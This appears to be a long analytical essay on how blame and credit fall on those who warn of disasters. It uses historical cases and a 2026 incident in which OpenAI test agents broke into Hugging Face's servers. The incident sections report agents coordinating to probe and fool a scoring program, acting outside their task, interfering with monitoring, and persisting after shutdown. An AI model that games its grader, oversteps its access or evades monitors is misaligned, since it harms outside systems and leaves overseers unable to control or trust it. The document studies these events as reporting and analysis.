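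Even so, a Pew Research Center survey in June 2020 found that 25% of American adults thought powerful people had definitely or probably planned the pandemic. That belief was broader than the claim about Event 201, and many of those people may never have heard of the exercise. The accusation did not end the organisers' influence. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins centre, later advised the Biden administration on its COVID-19 response.

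Australia's 2019–20 fires killed 33 people directly and destroyed more than 3,000 homes. Barnaby Joyce, a former deputy prime minister, said environmentalists had made the fires worse by obstructing hazard-reduction burning, in which crews burn undergrowth in mild weather so later fires have less fuel. The Australian Greens replied that their policy supported such burning. Shane Fitzsimmons, who led the Rural Fire Service in New South Wales, said the main obstacle was a shortage of days with suitable weather.

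A New South Wales inquiry in 2020 attributed the fires mainly to extreme drought and dangerous fire weather, and said that climate change had clearly played a part. A national royal commission found that same year that reducing fuel can help firefighters but may have little effect in extreme conditions. It also recommended that governments make the approval process for hazard reduction clearer and faster. Joyce was therefore right that the process needed improvement, but neither inquiry blamed environmentalists for the disaster.

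In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. Governor Greg Abbott told Fox News that the failure of wind and solar power had left the state short of electricity and showed how deadly the Green New Deal, a set of climate proposals, would be. In other statements, he acknowledged that gas and coal plants had also failed.

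Some wind turbines did freeze. But in a report on the blackout that November, federal regulators and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards found that 58% of the generating units with unplanned failures ran on natural gas and 27% on wind. The main causes were frozen equipment and a shortage of gas. After a cold spell in 2011, the same two bodies had recommended protecting power plants against winter weather, but many owners had not done it. Texas made such protection compulsory in 2021. It also kept building wind farms, so the accusation did the industry little lasting harm.

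Abbott made his accusation while millions of people still had no power, nine months before investigators published their findings. An accusation made early in a dispute over a disaster's causes has plenty of time to spread before anyone can check it.

### Who gets accused, and who does not

| Case | Said or done beforehand | Who got the blame | What became of those who warned or advised | Policy afterwards |
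|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Boisjoly and other engineers opposed a cold launch | NASA and Thiokol managers | Employer sidelined Boisjoly; he later won an award | New joints and launch procedures |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Born wanted to review the rules on derivatives | Financial firms and regulators | Lost the policy fight; won praise ten years later | Regulation of derivatives in 2010 |
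| Titan, 2023 | Lochridge listed 26 safety problems | OceanGate and its chief executive | Employer fired and sued him; investigators supported his concerns | Better handling of complaints; stricter rules proposed |
| New Orleans levees, 2005 | Van Heerden modelled storm surges | Army Corps of Engineers, for the levee failures | Lost his job; settled his lawsuit | New flood defences |
| L'Aquila, 2009 | An official told residents there was no danger | Seven experts and officials, six of whom won acquittals | The official received a two-year sentence | Regular forecasts of earthquake probabilities |
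| Event 201 and COVID-19 | Organisers rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic | Online accusers blamed the organisers | One organiser advised the White House | None linked to the exercise |
| Australian fires, 2019–20 | Former fire chiefs and environmentalists warned about climate change | Inquiries pointed to drought and weather; some politicians blamed environmentalists | No official penalty | Review of hazard-reduction rules recommended |
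| Texas blackout, 2021 | Federal regulators urged winter protection in 2011 | Investigators pointed mainly to gas and freezing; the governor first blamed wind and solar | Regulators escaped blame; wind power kept growing | Compulsory winter protection |

Outsiders who warn of a harm seem to be blamed for it only if they have held power, got a policy adopted or have some link to the cause. Employees are different because their employers can punish them. Thiokol and OceanGate treated Boisjoly and Lochridge badly for embarrassing or obstructing the company, but neither man faced a serious public accusation of causing the deaths he had tried to prevent.

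Born had held power but lost the argument over policy, so nobody could blame the crisis on her rules. If Congress had let her regulate derivatives in 1998 and the market had crashed a year later, her opponents could have said the 13 bankers were right, even if the crash had another cause.

In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, David Sencer, the director of the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but several hundred people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and investigators linked the vaccine to a small increase in risk. Sencer lost his job in early 1977. Unlike most people who give warnings, he had persuaded the government to act, so his warning led to visible harm.

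Australia and Texas offer better comparisons, because each had more than one possible target for blame. In April 2019, Greg Mullins, a former fire commissioner, and more than 20 other retired fire chiefs asked Australia's prime minister for a meeting to warn him about worsening fires. They had no power over land management, and politicians looking for someone to blame focused on environmentalists, who had influenced how governments managed forests. In Texas, the regulators who had urged winter protection were hard to accuse of causing the blackout. Wind power was easier to blame, because it supplied a sizeable share of the state's electricity and some of the turbines had failed.

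Event 201 fits the pattern least well. Its organisers had powerful backers, but they had no power over the outbreak and had done nothing that could have caused it. Their scenario's resemblance to the pandemic should not count as a link to the cause, because then every accurate warning would have such a link and no case could count against the pattern. Counting only actions that could have affected the outcome is more useful, though it makes Event 201 an exception. An advocate who has never held power or got a policy adopted is therefore safer from blame, but not immune, especially if her prediction is detailed and her funders are famous.

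### Virus research and the origin of COVID-19

Besides the biosecurity experts who worried about risky virus research, some virologists had warned of a pandemic before COVID-19. They collected and studied animal viruses to learn which might infect people. If the COVID-19 virus came from an animal market, they were right about the danger and had no part in causing it, but if it came from research in Wuhan, some of those who had warned about bat viruses may have helped cause the pandemic.

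The best-known example is EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit led by the zoologist Peter Daszak. It had warned for years that bat coronaviruses threatened people, and it passed some of its federal research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In January 2025 the US health department barred Daszak and the organisation from federal funding for five years. The department said EcoHealth had failed to supervise and report on the research properly. It did not find that the research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

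The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared important data.

This case differs from Event 201 and the Texas blackout because nobody has established what part, if any, these researchers played in the harm. Until someone does, nobody can say whether blaming them is scapegoating. Even if the virus leaked from a laboratory, that would not justify blaming virologists who had nothing to do with the work in Wuhan.

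Some AI safety researchers could face a similar accusation because they train models to deceive or misbehave so they can study the behaviour under controlled conditions. If such a model escaped, or if another group copied the method and caused harm, investigators would have good reason to ask whether the research had contributed.

### Warnings that nobody remembers

These cases cannot show how often people who give warnings are vindicated, punished or accused. Journalists and historians remember Boisjoly because Challenger exploded. An engineer who opposed a launch that went well probably has no biography, and her employer may have thought the success proved her wrong. Cases with a hearing, a lawsuit or a dramatic firing also leave better records than cases where a manager listened and fixed the problem.

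An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 employees each warn of a disaster, and 20 of those disasters happen. Employers had punished 5 of the 20 people who were right and treated the other 15 decently. Journalists write about 4 of the 5 who were punished, because their stories are more interesting, but only 1 of the other 15. A reader who knows only these five cases would conclude that employers punish 80% of the people who turn out to be right, but the true figure is 25%. She would also know nothing about the other 980 people, some of whom were wrong and some of whom prevented the disaster they had warned about.

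The year 2000 computer bug shows how hard it can be to tell mistaken warnings from successful ones. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers such as Peter de Jager, who published a widely read warning in 1993, feared failures in banks, power stations and government offices. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the threat had been a hoax.

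The Y2K bug did cause failures. A few days before the new year, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they could not handle dates in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A computer fault also interrupted the processing of images from American spy satellites for several days.

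Critics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, had a better argument than the claim that the bug was a hoax. They pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. If the bug had been as dangerous as people feared, they should have suffered much more. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses often used software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone, relied less on old computer systems, or could repair faults as they appeared. Both sides may be partly right, since the work could have prevented serious failures in some large systems and been excessive elsewhere.

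AI safety advocates would face the same argument if strict rules came into force and no disaster followed. They could answer it better with records of specific faults that tests found and developers repaired. Comparing similar systems with and without those repairs would provide even better evidence.

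## Who was held responsible for the AI break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed or confirmed that their own models had entered outside companies' systems. These break-ins are the closest we have come to a real test of how a warning shot affects safety advocates. The test was fairly easy because the damage was limited and the public learned within days whose agents were responsible.

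### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. As KQED explained, the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their answers. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.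 Some agents joined in even though they had noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the whole operation did not improve the agents' scores. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers days earlier, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them.

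The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. So the disaster the commenter imagined, in which nobody could tell whose AI was responsible, could happen. This time the uncertainty lasted less than a week because OpenAI found the evidence and disclosed it.

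Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged the models' behaviour reckless because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

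### Who opened an investigation

Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI within weeks. Ogles (2026), the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent a mild letter on 31 July about making test environments more secure. A letter published by the Office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, was harsher. Its signatories wanted hearings, a full investigation of OpenAI's "culpability" and federal guardrails.

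In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, as CyberScoop reported. They demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show it could test responsibly. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company.

Alabama went further by opening its own investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

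Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September through the disaster management subcommittee he chairs. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he called it reckless to keep testing after staff had detected problems. He also accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop.

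The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating, as are Montana and Florida. The table gives the latest known step in each case. On 3 November, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) listed all of these inquiries as current.

| Who | Allegation or subject | Latest known step |
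|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee (Hawley) | OpenAI recklessly continued testing and withheld details | 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October |
| FTC | The incident; an investigation is not yet an accusation | Investigation open in early November |
| 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI was unable or unwilling to make its products safe | August letter demanding a halt to such tests |
| Alabama | Lack of oversight; possible breach of consumer protection law | Subpoena announced on 24 August |
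| Montana | The incident, which the state treats as a data breach | Investigation open in early November |
| Florida | The incident, as part of a court case against OpenAI | Request for a temporary injunction, an order that applies before a trial |
| California | OpenAI endangered and misled the public | Lawsuit filed on 16 November |

Republicans (Bird, Marshall and Hawley) and Democrats (Casar and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta) both blamed the developer. After Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, party labels made people more likely to blame the other party's officials. In this case, one company's software attacked another company, so neither party had an obvious ally to protect or opponent to accuse.

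### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. In the nuisance claim, he argues that OpenAI's testing puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk.

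The central accusation is that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In the path model, these are claims about duty and capacity.

He also accuses the company of deception. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. The figures do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and many may have been minor.

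Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers, the penalty would be $500 million. The orders to change its practices could affect OpenAI more than either penalty.

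OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he lists what OpenAI has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

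Bonta also has a record to defend. OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company under an agreement with his office, so people could ask what he did to make sure it behaved safely. Suing OpenAI directs attention to the company instead. Research on blame avoidance predicts this kind of motive, but his allegations could still be true.

The lawsuit could affect what developers are willing to disclose. Bonta cites OpenAI's published findings, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to interfere with monitoring. Developers might conclude that publishing such research gives prosecutors evidence, or that hiding incidents is riskier, since the gap between 80 and 27 is now part of the case. Their conclusion will depend partly on whether the court punishes OpenAI mainly for the incidents or for not disclosing them.

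### Did officials investigate the people who had warned?

None of these inquiries targets a safety advocate or an evaluator for warning about AI. Hawley used the warnings to justify his investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI". His inquiry covers those wider claims as well as the hack.

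In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, relied on METR's findings and then criticised OpenAI for restricting METR's work. The letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

METR's own account is similar but more favourable to OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for four more days in total, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning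 to thirty. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report noted.

These terms left out the matters on which OpenAI was most open to blame: the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not whether managers had been negligent. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of those limits, including the question of why OpenAI had not stopped the test when it discovered that the agents were communicating.

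METR also admitted that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Even though OpenAI cooperated, METR felt some pressure from depending on a developer for access.

Officials had little reason to blame METR or outside campaigners for the hack. OpenAI was the obvious target for anyone angry about it, because the company had run the test, had admitted that its agents were responsible and had enough money to pay penalties.

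Anthropic's position is more complicated because it builds AI and is also well known for warning about it. The FTC investigation appears to cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If so, Anthropic is under investigation for what its models may have done, not for its warnings.

Employees ran a greater risk than outsiders. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes, and they consider the firings telling. The timing alone does not prove why OpenAI fired them, but the case resembles those of Boisjoly and Lochridge.

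### "Rogue" agents or bad management?

OpenAI calls its agents' behavior "misaligned", meaning that it conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks, and says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Journalists often used a stronger word, "rogue". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran an early Associated Press story under the title *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

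Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that a model has no intentions of its own and that its outputs result from human decisions, so talk of "rogue agents" hides the people who made those decisions. They prefer to call the incident a failure of ordinary technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence.

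Their main evidence is a list of decisions taken from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others and using the internet when it was not allowed to. OpenAI did not shut anything down.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, a second alert revealed a serious compromise of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face.
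- On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training two days later and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

The final shutdown came 64 days after the first observation. That gap is strong evidence that people at OpenAI had chances to prevent the attack, but weaker evidence that any one person knew enough to do so. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand how important the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. In the path model, that might reduce the blame on those leaders, but it would reduce the company's blame less, because the company had a duty to get such information to them. NASA had failed in the same way before the Challenger launch.

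OpenAI has a reasonable defence on several other points. Developers need to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and a test with every safeguard switched on would underestimate the danger. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the conditions it uses for ChatGPT, and that its usual review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These findings are reassuring about ChatGPT, but they do not explain why OpenAI ran thousands of agents without equivalent protection, especially after the first alerts.

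OpenAI's argument that other laboratories had the same problem is also only partly convincing. It suggests that OpenAI was not unusually careless, and perhaps that nobody yet knew how to run these tests safely. But if the behaviour was common, developers had more reason to expect it, and OpenAI itself notes that researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat to get higher scores. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

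Some security researchers thought the agents were less impressive than the headlines suggested. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told CNBC that the "front door was left open" in one part of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*). He was talking about accounts on other online services, some of them poorly protected, and he said it before METR and OpenAI published their reports in August. Those reports describe agents finding previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, so his remark does not describe the whole attack.

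The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. People had designed that training, so asking why the agents misbehaved revealed a human decision that a review of staff responses to alerts would have missed. Knowing what managers did is most useful for deciding who should pay, but preventing another attack also requires knowing why the agents took part in this one.

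Talk of rogue agents doesn't seem to have protected OpenAI so far, either. Blumenthal wrote of a "rogue operation" but still blamed the company. Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed the AI without excusing its developer. The language could still matter in court, where OpenAI's lawyers might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do.

Safety advocates have an interest in both descriptions. Many had warned that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes, and an agent that knowingly goes beyond its task fits that warning well. If the incident was only a badly run test, it supports a more ordinary warning about careless companies. Advocates can consistently say both that the agents were hard to control and that OpenAI should have stopped the test, but a critic who accepts only the second claim can condemn OpenAI without giving advocates much credit.

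### What the industry and the advocates wanted from it

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, companies were using the incident to argue about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many AI companies signed an open letter on 24 July urging the US government not to ban these models. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Three days after the letter, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for defending computer systems.

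The companies had some reason to worry about a ban. Axios had reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering banning leading Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. The companies feared that a frightening hack would make wider restrictions more likely.

Nvidia argued that the incident showed why defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model after a closed model refused to help. This is evidence that such models can help defenders, but we can infer little from it about how much they would help attackers. Nvidia also sells chips for running AI models, so it would benefit if more organisations ran their own models.

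Many safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. Open-weight models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, so criminals might soon be able to download models as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Users can sometimes remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall all the copies if it discovers a danger.

Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never called for a ban on open-weight models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before its release, whether open or closed. The dispute is therefore narrower than the companies' letter implied, since a person can oppose a ban and still want a test that some open-weight models would fail.

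In Boin and colleagues' terms, the alliance was defending a basically sound system against a threat, while many advocates said the incident had exposed a faulty system. The alliance's call for defensive tools is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted, but contrary to their expectation, OpenAI did not explain the incident away. It adopted the advocates' term, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, then signed a separate letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread AI cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

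### How much vindication followed?

Warnings about AI received a good deal of credit after the hack. Perrigo wrote in Time that it was the kind of warning shot advocates had long worried about, and Axios called it a "canonical event" for the most advanced AI. The Jerusalem Post quoted Marshall as saying it had shown that people's "worst fears about artificial intelligence are not just theoretical". Most of the credit went to the warnings rather than the people who had given them, and few officials named an advocate who had been right. Marshall, for example, attributed the fears to Alabamians and Americans in general.

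The case against OpenAI also relied less on the advocates' general warnings than on the company's own alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists what staff had seen but not acted on, and Bonta accuses the company of ignoring warning signs. This fits the expectation that specific, dated warnings increase a developer's blame more than general ones do.

Evaluators gained some influence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study an incident that it could have investigated alone, and senators used their findings. The Decoder reported that METR then called for independent investigations with much deeper access, including complete records, interviews with staff and permission to run the models involved. OpenAI had given METR some of this access on terms it set, but another developer could refuse to give any. Campaigners outside the companies seem to have gained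 less from the incident itself. The letter from Casar's office called for hearings, where advocates might be able to testify if invited.

It is unclear how much of Congress's later attention came from the hack. Ogles' letter, the states' demand and Alabama's subpoena all came in July and August, when the incident was the main reason to act. Hawley's inquiry came after several AI researchers publicly warned of extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connects the inquiry to the backlash that followed one of those warnings. The hack may have made people more willing to believe the researchers, but Hawley might not have acted without their warnings.

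OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. It also promised to limit the pace of new capabilities when its safeguards fell behind. Advocates had wanted precautions of this kind, and the more pessimistic of them had not expected an AI company to slow down after an incident. However, OpenAI said it made some of the changes partly because of the ability of its next model, Astra.

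A company can reverse a promise it made to itself, so these changes do not yet count as adopted policy. The 15 attorneys general came closer to what many advocates want when they demanded that OpenAI stop certain tests until it could run them safely, but a letter cannot force a company to stop. Members of Congress had asked for federal guardrails, but Congress had not enacted any by early December. If California wins, a judge could turn some of OpenAI's promises into binding orders. Those orders would apply only to OpenAI, although Anthropic, Meta and Google had break-ins too.

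## Why were safety advocates attacked in September 2026, and did the public agree?

For seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the officials who opened inquiries into the hack blamed the company. Then, in mid-September, after an Anthropic employee had resigned in public and the heads of several AI companies had asked to slow the technology down, the Trump administration began a campaign against people who warn about AI. The timing suggests that the administration turned on the advocates because their demands were gaining support, not because it held them responsible for the hack.

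### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the thread at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI received. The thread clearly reached far beyond the usual audience for AI research, even though one person can account for many views.

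Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. His two reasons, summarised in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had shown in July what a large group of them could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that weekend that slowing down would be worth the downsides,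 and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight. The July hack had therefore become evidence for a policy that many advocates had wanted for years.

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of social media posts. He called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX", and wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

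In the posts, Trump treated the warnings as one more attack on him. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) notes that he listed them alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

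Other officials then gave the conspiracy a name, effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), published on 15 September, reports both remarks. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported in Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

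The following week a memo began circulating in the White House. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that its followers put shrimp before families and hypothetical future people before the living. He or she listed abortion and veganism among the movement's concerns and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor until he went to prison for fraud. The adviser also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, though neither identifies as an effective altruist.

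### The reasons officials gave

Trump's main policy argument was about China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In the same remarks, he said the government could add guardrails but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. On this view, anyone who slows American companies helps China, whatever their intentions.

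That argument is strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies. Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, which is meant to keep any one country from gaining an advantage. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown too, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). He could reasonably doubt that China would keep such an agreement, which is a reason to expect the advocates' policy to fail but not evidence that they invented the danger.

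Economic growth was another reason for the attacks. Shares in AI companies had pushed up the American stock market, and Forlini reports that the administration feared a slowdown could sink it. A president can also claim investments in data centres, chip factories and power plants as achievements. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits the personal tone of the posts.

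David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI "czar", argued that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", which included former Biden officials, was pushing for regulation. When the warnings spread in September, he and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that they were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They connected the timing to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI, which threatens companies that sell closed models.

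This suspicion was at least eleven months old. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. The events of September 2026 gave the accusation a much larger audience. They also put OpenAI in an odd position, because its chief executive was now among those calling for restraint.

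The accusers disagreed about who would gain. Some said that OpenAI and Anthropic were exaggerating the danger to entrench their power, while Trump said that regulation would ruin such companies. Both claims cast doubt on the warnings, but the same regulation could not both entrench these companies and ruin them.

Trump's allies seem to have concentrated on Amodei for political reasons. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, but people close to the campaign told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and focus on safety made him an easy foil. Altman, by contrast, had met Trump the week before at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. The invented president in the blackout example chose his culprit in a similar way. A less cynical explanation is that Amodei had written the longest and most alarming essay, and Anthropic had already quarrelled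 with the administration that year, including over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a security risk.

Effective altruism was a convenient target for similar reasons. A 2024 survey of the movement, which Forlini cites, found that 70% of members leaned left, most were highly educated, and the average age was 32. Few Americans outside the movement knew enough to contradict what officials told them about it. The hostility extended beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

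Forlini concludes that attacking the movement became a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turned into legislation. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a reaction to the hack, because Trump's posts came within two days of Amodei's essay but almost two months after OpenAI's admission.

### Who spread the attacks online

Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), an analysis for the newsletter *Model Republic*, is the most detailed account of the online campaign. Johnston, who himself campaigns on AI, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy and that existing liability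 law makes new regulation unnecessary.

Each line of attack had existed for some time but became much more common right after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Johnston thinks the essay probably drew attention to METR. The evaluator had gained influence after the hack, and now it also had political opponents.

Johnston found that an overlapping set of accounts had produced and amplified much of the material. He names:

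- the White House and the *All-In* podcast;
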